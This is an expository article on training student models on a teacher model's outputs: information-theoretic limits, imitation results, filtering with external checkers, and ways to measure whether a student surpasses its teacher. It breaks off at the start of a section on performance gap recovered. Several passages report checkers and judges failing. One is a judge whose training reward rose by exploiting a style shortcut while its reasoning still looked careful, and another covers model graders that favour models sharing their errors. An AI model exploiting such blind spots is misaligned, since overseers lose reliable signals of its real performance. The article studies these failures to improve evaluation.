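The argument does hold for the capital of Australia. This teacher would answer "Sydney" whether the capital were Canberra, Melbourne or Perth, so its answer carries no information about which of them is right, and asking again won't help. The same is true of a pattern the teacher never learned, like the 11th direction in the house-price example. A student can also waste information that the labels do contain, for example by sampling from a pool of teachers instead of picking their most probable answer.

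### Where other information gets in

The condition fails as soon as anything else correlated with the truth reaches the student. Let *W* stand for everything the student has besides the teacher's labels. The limit then becomes

I(*Y*; *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *T*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *T*)

where the last term is what *W* reveals about the truth that the labels don't. Li and colleagues call a training pipeline open if this term is positive and closed if it is zero. They count a fixed teacher as an outside signal, because they ask whether a model can improve on its own earlier self. For a student that has to exceed its teacher, the teacher's labels are already in *T*, and only other sources count.

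Pretraining is usually the largest source of information beyond the teacher's labels. A student pretrained on an atlas has information about capitals that didn't come from the teacher. This is true even if the teacher was pretrained on the same atlas, because only the information missing from the labels counts. A teacher and student with identical pretraining can therefore still form an open pipeline.

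Unlabelled inputs can give the student more information than the labels do. Suppose 1,000 photographs show two species of bird and fall into two clearly separate groups, one for each species. The student then needs only one more bit of information, which is which group is which species. The 60% teacher can supply that bit with about 100 labels, and the student can then name all 1,000 birds. This depends on the assumption that the groups correspond to species. If one group was instead photographed on grass and the other on sand, the same student will be confidently wrong about many of the birds. The assumption also needs a source, usually pretraining or whoever designed the student.

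External checkers, such as programs that run code or verify proofs, also add information the teacher didn't supply, because their results don't depend on the teacher. A person who picks which labels to keep adds information too. Zenil and colleagues point out that training on selected examples reproduces the selection, and that the loss can't determine what the selection should have been. A developer who deletes labels that look wrong therefore puts some of their own knowledge into the student, even if they never write a label.

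Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, with no other source of information about which were correct. The model decided whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. The answers stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its criticisms looked plausible in every round.

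Li and colleagues' general conclusion, that synthetic data improves a model only in an open pipeline, is stronger than their proof. The inequality shows that a closed pipeline cannot add information, but accuracy can still rise in one. A student that learns a noisy teacher's majority answers gains accuracy without any outside input. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative, and it does not predict how much data a pipeline needs.

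An open pipeline doesn't guarantee a gain either. In another experiment, the researchers trained a judge on correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct solutions came from a verbose family of models and all the incorrect ones from a terse family. The labels were accurate, but the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again after the researchers balanced the sources.

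### What computation can add

Some knowledge follows from the labels but takes work to extract. Suppose a teacher has written that 53 × 59 = 3,127 but answers yes when asked whether 3,127 is prime. A student that connects these two labels could use the first to correct the second. A learner with unlimited computing power would need nothing added to the labels, because it could derive all their consequences at once, but real students and teachers have limited computing power.

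Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what such a learner can gain. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit, and choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average of log₂(1/probability that *P* gives the data)

The length of the chosen program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It measures the structure the learner can use, while the other term measures what looks random to the learner. A long string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program does much better than a short one that gives heads and tails equal chances.

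They tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

| Rule | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Learned quickly, with little structure to find |
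| Rule 30 | Made no progress, and the output looked random throughout |
| Rule 54 | Kept improving with more computing power and found a lot of structure |

The first row fully determines the last, so in Shannon's theory the last row adds no information under any of the rules. But the three cases are very different for a limited learner. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a small program and determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero needed megabytes of weights to store what it had worked out from them.

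A student can learn skills that the source of its data never used. A novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name in the last chapter has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with the cellular automaton rule 30. They ran it for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. To predict the result well, the model had to work out the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen. The program that generated the data never had to do this. The models succeeded, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

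In an easier version, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols by drawing each symbol according to a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The program only had to look up the probabilities. The model learned to look up the visible probabilities and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, and its final loss matched the loss expected from combining both methods.

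These experiments don't include a teacher that makes mistakes, so they don't show a student becoming more accurate than one. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner finds, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Models they trained on chess games with the final position written before the moves acquired more structure than models trained with it written after. After further training, the position-first models were much better at judging who was ahead in a position, but the two groups were equally good at solving chess puzzles.

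Zenil and colleagues put the opposite case, that computation never creates information about the world. They give the example of a list with a single 1 hidden among *n* zeros and ones, and a learner that can inspect only *b* entries. What it learns about the position of the 1 is

log₂ *n* − [(*n* − *b*)/*n*] log₂(*n* − *b*)

With 1,024 entries, a learner that inspects half of them gets 5.5 bits of information on average, and one that inspects them all gets 10. Further work cannot yield more, because the list contains only 10 bits.

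Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both papers accept the data processing inequality and hold that a limited learner can get more out of the same data by computing more. Finzi and colleagues call this creating information because their measure depends on the learner's computing power, while Zenil and colleagues call it gaining access to information because mutual information does not depend on that power. On either account, a student might correct the mistake about 3,127 by calculation, but no amount of calculation would let it correct Sydney to Canberra as Australia's capital.

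They differ more on how far ordinary training exploits this possibility. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on streams of digits that small programs produced. A predictor that gave even 10% of its weight to a simple frequency-counting method could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that method. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Digit streams are an unusual task for a language model, and Zenil and colleagues exempt newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they describe as no longer purely statistical. The result is still a reason not to assume that a student has worked out everything its labels imply.

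### Imitating a stronger model

Many people believed that the first language models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, using students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their broad training set contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. They also made targeted sets, such as 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

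About 70 crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests with known answers gave a different picture:

| Model | Training on ChatGPT's answers | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| 7B student | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| 7B student | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
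| 13B student | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| 13B student | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| 13B student | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The summary scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. On factual questions, broad imitation made both students less accurate, and adding more of the same data did not help. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the 13B model also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after the full training, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The crowd workers, who were not experts, often missed the errors in answers written in this style.

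The broad labels covered few of the facts being tested, and the students had not learned those facts in pretraining either. Training on the targeted labels worked much better with far less data, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13B student and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that starting with a better pretrained student helps more than adding more answers to the training set.

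The students in these results were weaker than their teacher, and none in the table exceeded it. The results are also dated. The students were early models, the training set was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, and the researchers used only simple ways of collecting answers. Later work on reasoning has shown that imitation can transfer more than style. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, imitation accounted for nearly all of a student's large gain in mathematics when the teacher was a further-trained version of the same model, but it left the student well below a much larger teacher. Both teachers scored every token of the student's own solutions, which gives the student much more information than a finished answer would.

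### Can a model that imitates people surpass them?

The best-known argument against imitation concerns human teachers. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot produce superhuman ones across many important subjects. Human text does not contain theorems and scientific discoveries that people have yet to make. They imagine a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which would explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these by making predictions and running experiments. A model would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" if it had no such contact with the world.

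Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when people grade a model's work before anyone has tried it out. An expert who reads a cake recipe can reject a good one, and a model that trains on the expert's verdicts will never learn to suggest it. Someone who eats the cake provides a signal that doesn't depend on the expert's opinion. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

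They are describing a closed pipeline, and their argument is sound for facts that no text contains. It is less convincing as a limit on what a student can do with existing texts. An older post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, points out that text also records the world its authors observed. For example, people have posted many games between chess programs that play better than any human, and a model that predicted those moves well would have to play at the same level. Similarly, Kepler found the shape of the planets' orbits in Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, which Brahe had interpreted differently.

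Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to know something the scientists needed an experiment to find out. The training objective therefore does not stop rewarding greater ability just because the model has matched the people who wrote the text.

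Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that one can infer little about what a trained model will achieve from what its objective rewards. The rule 30 experiment supports both sides. The models learned to infer what the data's source never had to, but if the effort doubles with every hidden cell, ten more cells require about a thousand times as much effort. No realistic model will learn to factor very large numbers this way, however many examples it is trained on.

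A student that perfectly predicted its teacher's answers would also predict the mistakes. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess and perform that person's errors without being prone to them herself. If she took a test in character, she would get the same score as that person. Similarly, a student can learn that Australia's capital is Canberra and still answer "Sydney" because its teacher does. Learning to predict its teachers might give a student more knowledge than they have, but turning that knowledge into better answers requires something else, such as low-temperature sampling or further training with a checker.

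*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 post, argues that labels have another kind of limit because a person's answers don't convey the person's ability to keep learning. In the discussion, its author imagines a language model that saw no linear algebra in training and is then given several textbooks on it in its prompt. A person could master the books in a few months and solve new problems. The author predicts that the model could not, because its weights no longer change and it would have to process pages of concepts it has never learned afresh for each word it writes. Others in the discussion reply that the model could write itself explanations and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Nobody has run the experiment. If the author is right, a student could exceed its human teachers when its training ends but fall behind them later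 as they learn more.

### Naming the source of a correction

The argument from information is most useful when applied to one mistake at a time. For every input where the teacher is wrong and the student is supposed to be right, it should be possible to name where the correct answer could have come from:

| Possible source | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The teacher's other answers | The correct answer is the most common one when the teacher answers repeatedly |
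| Other teachers | The correct answer leads when all the teachers' answers are pooled |
| Labels on similar inputs | The teacher is right about most close variations of the question |
| Calculation | The correct answer follows from other things the teacher has said |
| The student's design | The mistake depends on something the student cannot see or is slow to learn |
| Pretraining | The student gave the correct answer before it saw any of the teacher's labels |
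| The teacher's own training | The correct answer became more likely between the teacher's earlier and later versions, and the student extrapolates |
| Selection or checking | A person or program with other knowledge removed wrong labels |

A developer can estimate the student's maximum accuracy before training. Suppose a teacher answers 500 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the developer finds a possible source of correction for 60 of the mistakes. For the other 40, as in the example of Australia's capital, nothing in the labels or the student points to the right answer. Even if the student corrected all 60 and kept all of the teacher's correct answers, its accuracy would be 92%, apart from lucky guesses. To justify a forecast of 95%, the developer would have to identify another source of correction.

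After training, the developer can check the student's actual corrections in the same way. Some will have no visible source, and a few of those can be expected by chance. If the questions have four options, a student guessing at random on the 40 questions where the developer found no source for a correction will get about 10 right. If it gets 30 right, the likely explanations are that it saw the test answers during pretraining, that the answer key contains the same mistakes as the student, or that the developer missed a source.

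A correction can have several plausible sources, and a developer can test whether it depends on one of them by removing that source and training again. If a student that starts from random weights makes the same correction, it didn't need pretraining. If the correction disappears when the developer puts the rejected labels back, it depended on whoever or whatever rejected them.

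## Filtering the teacher's answers with an external checker

An external checker (a program, a person or another model) can pick out a correct answer that the teacher gives only occasionally. The teacher answers each question, often several times, and the checker accepts or rejects each answer. The student then trains only on the accepted ones. Researchers call this procedure rejection sampling.

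Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and makes the same mistake in the other 90%. Majority voting and low-temperature sampling both return the mistake. A perfect checker adds information that the teacher's answers lack, which is which ones are correct. It rejects the mistake every time, so the student trains only on the correct solution.

### How accurate the accepted answers are

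Let *p* be the teacher's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A share *p·t* of all answers is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)·*f* is wrong and accepted. Therefore

accuracy of the accepted answers = *p·t* ÷ [*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

Suppose a teacher with 40% accuracy gives 100 answers, and a checker accepts right answers at a rate of *t* = 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of *f* = 0.1. The checker accepts 36 of the 40 right answers and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 42 accepted answers, or 86%, are right. If *f* is 0.6, it accepts 36 wrong answers, and the accuracy of the accepted answers is only 50%. If *t* equals *f*, the accuracy stays at 40% and the filter only discards data.

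Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*. In the first case, it turns odds of 2 to 3 into 6 to 1. A very strict checker can therefore be better than a balanced one. With *t* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.01, 95% of the accepted answers are right, though the teacher has to generate over three times as many answers to fill a training set of the same size.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the "verifier gain" as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the teacher's accuracy, which is 46 points in the first case. Across 144 pairs of models, this gain predicted how much accuracy improved when the teacher kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. In an audit in *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates images for training vision models, the checker accepted 99 of 109 correct examples and 1 of 31 wrong ones, raising accuracy from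 78% to 99%.

In reinforcement learning, where the checker's verdicts serve as rewards, the difference *t* − *f* determines how fast the model learns. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, with the difference fixed at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With a perfect checker, it scored 20.8. False accepts therefore seem to do more harm in reinforcement learning too.

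### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a threshold for questions with two possible answers. With unlimited data, a linear student learns the correct rule if

teacher's error rate < 1 ÷ (1 + *f*/*t*)

If fewer than half of the accepted labels are right, the student learns the exact opposite of the correct rule. Without a filter, this happens when the teacher is wrong more than 50% of the time, as with random label noise. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers (*t* = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.1), it happens only when the teacher is wrong more than 90% of the time.

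In simulations with limited data, a student trained on answers filtered by a perfect checker was as accurate as one trained on the same number of ground-truth labels. A weak checker worked best with about 10,000 accepted examples, and larger training sets produced worse students. Feng and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. More data may let the student fit the errors that get past the checker, as happened with too many labels in the linear models discussed earlier.

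The teacher was a small transformer trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its accuracy was 20.2%, counting answers within 1% of the truth as right. It often produced a right answer without rating it most probable. When it listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but its top-rated candidate was right for only 19.2%.

Students trained on this teacher's unfiltered answers did worse than the teacher, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tried checkers that accepted every right answer and a fixed share of wrong ones. The student began to beat the teacher when that share fell to about 54%, at which point, by the formula, only 32% of the accepted answers were right. The threshold of one half does not apply to this task, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another,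 so the right answer can be the most common one without being the majority.

In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues scored a teacher's summaries of news articles by their overlap with human-written ones and kept the best eighth. A student trained on these beat a model trained on the full set of human-written summaries. This checker relied on ground truth. When a stronger model, Llama-3, instead selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, the student did about as well as with random selection. The teacher's own selection worked better, so a stronger model is not always a better checker. The teacher may have selected summaries that are easy to learn.

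### Losing the hard questions

A student can still perform poorly when its training set has no errors. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Out of every 100 answers, a perfect checker accepts 45 to easy questions and 5 to hard ones, so hard questions make up 10% of the training set but half of the test. A student that masters the easy questions and learns nothing new about the hard ones scores 55%, only 5 points above the teacher.

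An imperfect checker adds a second problem, because the overall accuracy of the accepted answers hides a difference between the two groups:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the training set, perfect checker | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the training set, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 | 82% | 18% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers, same checker | 99% | 50% |

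The accepted answers are 90% right overall, but half of those to hard questions are wrong.

This filtering can discard many of the questions that are hard for the teacher. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, the teacher tried each question four times. It failed every attempt on 31,470 questions, about a quarter of the total, so they were left out of this stage of training. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a filtered dataset based on a collection of competition problems. Problems at the hardest level were the largest group in the original collection, but over half of them were missing from the filtered set, and the rest accounted for only 10.5% of its examples.

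The usual remedy is to give the teacher more attempts at hard questions. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rounds of, for example, 2, 10 and 100 attempts. A teacher that is right 10% of the time has a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer in 22 attempts. If the checker is perfect, keeping one accepted answer per question then raises the share of hard questions in the training set to 47%.

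More attempts also give a flawed checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, 22 attempts at a question the teacher can never solve have a 90% chance of producing at least one false accept. Repeated sampling therefore needs a checker with a very low *f* on the hardest questions.

Language-model checkers also tend to reject more right answers on hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this across mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from that study showing that checkers rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of questions and 49% on the hardest. At those rates, and if the checker accepted no wrong answers, hard questions in the example above would make up only about 5% of the training set.

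### What a biased checker does

Two analyses of linear regression explain what happens when answers are numbers and the checker accepts those that are close enough. In both, the teacher has estimated coefficients from limited data and adds random noise to the answers it generates.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a checker that has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts answers near its own predictions. The checker reveals only whether it accepts each answer, but this filtering still pulls the student from the teacher's estimate towards the checker's. This reduces the variance that comes from the teacher's limited data but adds any bias the checker has.

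A simplified case with one coefficient shows the trade-off. Suppose the teacher's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 0.04, and filtering moves the student halfway to the checker's estimate. With unlimited accepted answers,

student's error = ¼ × 0.04 + ¼ × (checker's bias)²

An unbiased checker lowers the error from 0.04 to 0.01. A checker with a bias of 0.2 lowers it to 0.02, but one with a bias of 0.5 raises it to 0.07. The break-even bias is about 0.35, so a checker can be somewhat less accurate than the teacher and still help. In simulations by Yi and colleagues with eight coefficients, small biases also helped and large ones did harm. Even with an unbiased checker, the student still has some error after one round, because the accepted answers carry part of the teacher's error.

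In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) give the checker the exact truth and let it accept any answer within a tolerance δ. They find that the teacher's noise can be useful. Suppose the truth for some input is 10, the teacher's coefficients give 12, and the tolerance is 1. Without noise, the checker rejects this answer and keeps only answers to inputs where the teacher is within 1 of the truth. Those answers fit the teacher's coefficients exactly, so a linear student that trains on enough of them recovers the same coefficients and also answers 12. With noise, the teacher sometimes answers 10.5, which the checker keeps.

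If the noise is larger than the teacher's typical error and the student updates every coefficient, the error the student inherits is roughly proportional to (δ/noise)⁴, where δ is the checker's tolerance. Halving the tolerance then cuts that error to about a sixteenth and halves the number of accepted answers. Too much noise does harm, so an intermediate level is best. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to sampling temperature in a language model. By that analogy, a low temperature is a poor choice when a checker filters the teacher's answers, even though it often helps when there is no checker.

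Tighter checking can also make the student worse, even when the checker makes no mistakes. This happens when the student updates only some coefficients and keeps the teacher's values for the rest, like the many fine-tuning methods that update only part of a language model. Errors in the fixed coefficients act like extra noise in the accepted answers, and a tighter tolerance leaves fewer answers to average out that noise.

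### Code models limited by their tests

The most detailed evidence on imperfect filters comes from code generation. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues had a teacher, usually DeepSeek-V3, write programming problems, solutions and the tests for those solutions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 70,000 solutions that passed, plus a fixed set of public data.

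The student scored about 3 points higher when the teacher saw a candidate solution and wrote tests for its likely weak points than it did with simple tests. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it. The stricter filters had removed more of the hard problems. In a separate comparison that used a looser filter, students trained on sets rich in hard problems scored 6 points higher than those trained on sets rich in easy ones.

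Accepting solutions that passed only 60% to 80% of their tests usually produced better students than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the tests. On one difficult benchmark, a looser threshold lowered the student's score by half a point with simple tests and raised it by about a point with better tests.

Programmers then reviewed 300 Python solutions and the simple tests used to filter them. They judged only 21% of the test suites to be both correct and complete. Of the solutions that failed the teacher's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Agreement between the two sets of verdicts was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Chance agreement would mean that *t* equals *f*, so these simple tests were close to useless as a filter. This may help explain why filtering with model-written tests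 brought no improvement in an earlier comparison by Guha and colleagues, cited in the same paper.

The correctness of the solutions still mattered. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed, a student trained on solutions that passed most of their tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on solutions that failed nearly all of them.

### Comparing kinds of checker

Most of the measurements in this table come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined problems written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The figure for people comes from a study of dementia diagnosis cited in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

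| Checker | Most common failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares answers with a key | Rejects right answers in an unexpected format | Four settings accepted between 54% and 95% of equivalent answers |
| Formal proof checker | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | 4,833 possible faults in five benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by computer |
| Unit tests | Accept programs that fail on untested inputs | A patch known to be wrong passed in 28.5% of sampled tasks |
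| People | Disagree with each other, and are slow and expensive | Individual raters matched the agreed diagnosis 78% of the time |
| Language model | Accepts convincing errors | One accepted 34% of wrong answers to competition problems |

An answer key and a proof checker are well suited to filtering because *f* is close to zero when they are set up correctly. But an answer key requires ground truth, and a proof checker requires a translation of the problem into formal language. In one system where a model did the translating, 84.5% of the answers that passed were right.

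Whether a test wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects programs also depends partly on who wrote it. Human-written tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs, but in one audit, 62% of the model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the correct program.

People can follow an argument where no program can, but they need time and, as the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators showed, expertise.

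Models are the most flexible checkers but also the easiest to mislead. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe a problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each. The solution was wrong because it didn't account for the word "each", but a model trained to output only a score gave it a 0.999 probability of being right. A model trained to reason through each step before scoring gave it a probability of 0.0015.

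A model checker may also add little when the teacher is strong, because strong teachers make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker studied by Zhou and colleagues accepted a larger share of wrong answers as the teacher improved, rising from 32% to 83%. If the checker accepted 90% of right answers in both cases, filtering would raise the accuracy of a weak teacher's answers from 40% to 65%, but a strong teacher's only from 80% to 81%. Filtering can therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong teachers. With GPT-4o as the checker, it removed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B.

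### When the checker shares the teacher's errors

A checker that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia will accept that answer every time. Suppose a teacher gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the checker makes the same error as the teacher in half of the wrong answers. It accepts 36 right answers, 3 of the 30 ordinary mistakes and all 30 shared ones. Only 52% of the accepted answers are right, and 30 of the 33 remaining errors are systematic. The student will learn these systematic errors, while the errors that the filter removed are mostly ones the student might have averaged out anyway.

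Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that this is common. They tested 37 models as teachers and checkers on nine kinds of task. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Self-checking adds little, perhaps partly because some models already do it while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, while older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

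This seems to conflict with the summary experiment, in which the teacher selected better training data than Llama-3 did. But those models ranked summaries by the probability they assigned to each one, without judging whether it was correct. A checker from another family is a sensible default, but it needs testing on the task. Adding more checkers does not reliably solve the problem, because their errors can overlap. The survey cites a panel of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

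A developer can check whether the checker shares the teacher's errors by running it on a few hundred of the teacher's answers to questions whose correct answers are known. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates *t* as the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* as the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The developer can calculate *f* separately for mistakes that the teacher repeats and for mistakes that change between attempts. If *f* is much higher for the repeated mistakes, the checker probably shares the teacher's errors.

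Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the checker accepts 6 of 60 wrong answers, *f* could plausibly be between about 2% and 18%, and for a teacher that is right 40% of the time, between 77% and 96% of accepted answers could be correct. Labelling a random sample of accepted answers gives a more direct estimate of their accuracy, while labelling rejected ones shows what the filter discards. Both are worth breaking down by difficulty and question type, because a few weak spots can cause most of the errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 18 of 250 programming tasks accounted for about half of the wrong programs that passed their tests.

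### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that tests only the final answer can accept a solution that uses a wrong method. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but a student that learns this method will simplify 13/39 to 1/9 instead of 1/3. The formula for accepted answers counts such a solution as right, so it overstates the quality of the data whenever the student trains on full solutions.

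*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six kinds of flawed solutions that reach the right answer. In one kind, called "Miracle Steps", the model jumps to a correct result that does not follow from anything before it.

Jiang and colleagues found that training on a teacher's reasoning can improve a student's answers while making its reasoning worse. They trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, measured on the most common of 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. But a model that judged each step of the student's reasoning found errors in 50.3% of steps, up from 30.6% before training. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%, so the student had not simply copied its teacher's mistakes.

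Checking the final answers would not have removed the problem. The step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. The exact rates depend on the judging model, but a clinician who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source ranked the three sets the same way. The clinician found errors in 2.4% of the teacher's steps, 27.4% of the student's steps before training and 40.7% after it. The effect did not appear on the mathematics and general science questions that Jiang and colleagues tested. It seems to arise when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked.

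Some developers also filter solutions by their reasoning. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) first removes solutions with wrong answers, then uses a language model to remove those with invented or irrelevant steps. The language model can make mistakes in this second check. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested models on real pupils' work in which a misconception had led to a right answer. The better model detected 84% of these cases but raised about four false alarms for each correct detection, so a filter with that record would discard mostly sound solutions.

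*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found models of limited use for checking reasoning and relied on people to review each step. A developer can have people review a random sample of accepted solutions without telling them which model wrote each one, and ask them to ignore tone and confidence. An easier test is to change the numbers in a question, have the teacher apply the same method again, and compare the result with the new correct answer. Crossing out digits, for example, fails on almost any other fraction. This test suits calculations and code better than medical explanations, where the reviewer has to know whether each claim is true.

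## Testing whether a student has exceeded its teacher

A student can outscore its teacher without having learned anything from it. The student may already have been more accurate than the teacher before training, or the test may have favoured it. To rule out such explanations, a developer needs four scores on the same questions: the teacher's, the student's before training, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and an identical student's after training on ground-truth labels.

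### Setting up the comparison

The developer needs three separate sets of correct answers, none of them written by the teacher: one to train the comparison student, one for choices such as when to stop training, and one reserved for the final scoring. If the teacher also trained on correct answers, it should label questions it has not seen, because its answers to questions it trained on will be unusually accurate.

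Using a language model to grade the answers can bias the comparison. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of answers to hard exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge from the student's model family could therefore show a false gain, and one from the teacher's family could hide a real gain.

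Both models should get the same number of attempts at each question and the same sampling temperature, because temperature alone can decide the outcome, as it did in the chess experiment.

Suppose the teacher answers 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Splitting the students' results by whether the teacher was right might give:

| Model | Right on the teacher's 600 correct answers | Right on the teacher's 400 mistakes | Accuracy |
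|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 450 | 200 | 65% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 540 | 180 | 72% |
| Same student trained on ground truth | 520 | 280 | 80% |

The trained student beats the teacher by 12 points, but it was already 5 points ahead before training. With training, it gained 90 correct answers on questions the teacher got right and lost 20 on questions the teacher got wrong, so it picked up some of the teacher's skill along with some of its mistakes.

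The uncertainty in the 12-point lead depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Here the student corrects the teacher 180 times and loses 60 answers that the teacher had right. The standard error of the lead is

√[180 + 60 − (180 − 60)²/1,000] ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 points

so the lead is probably between 9 and 15 points. With 100 questions and the same proportions, it could be anywhere from 3 to 21.

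This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Training the student again with a different random seed will give a different score, so the developer should repeat the training several times. If three runs score 69%, 72% and 75%, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 65% to 79%. Three runs are enough to reveal large variation between runs but too few to measure a small gain.

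### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often combine three of the four scores into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

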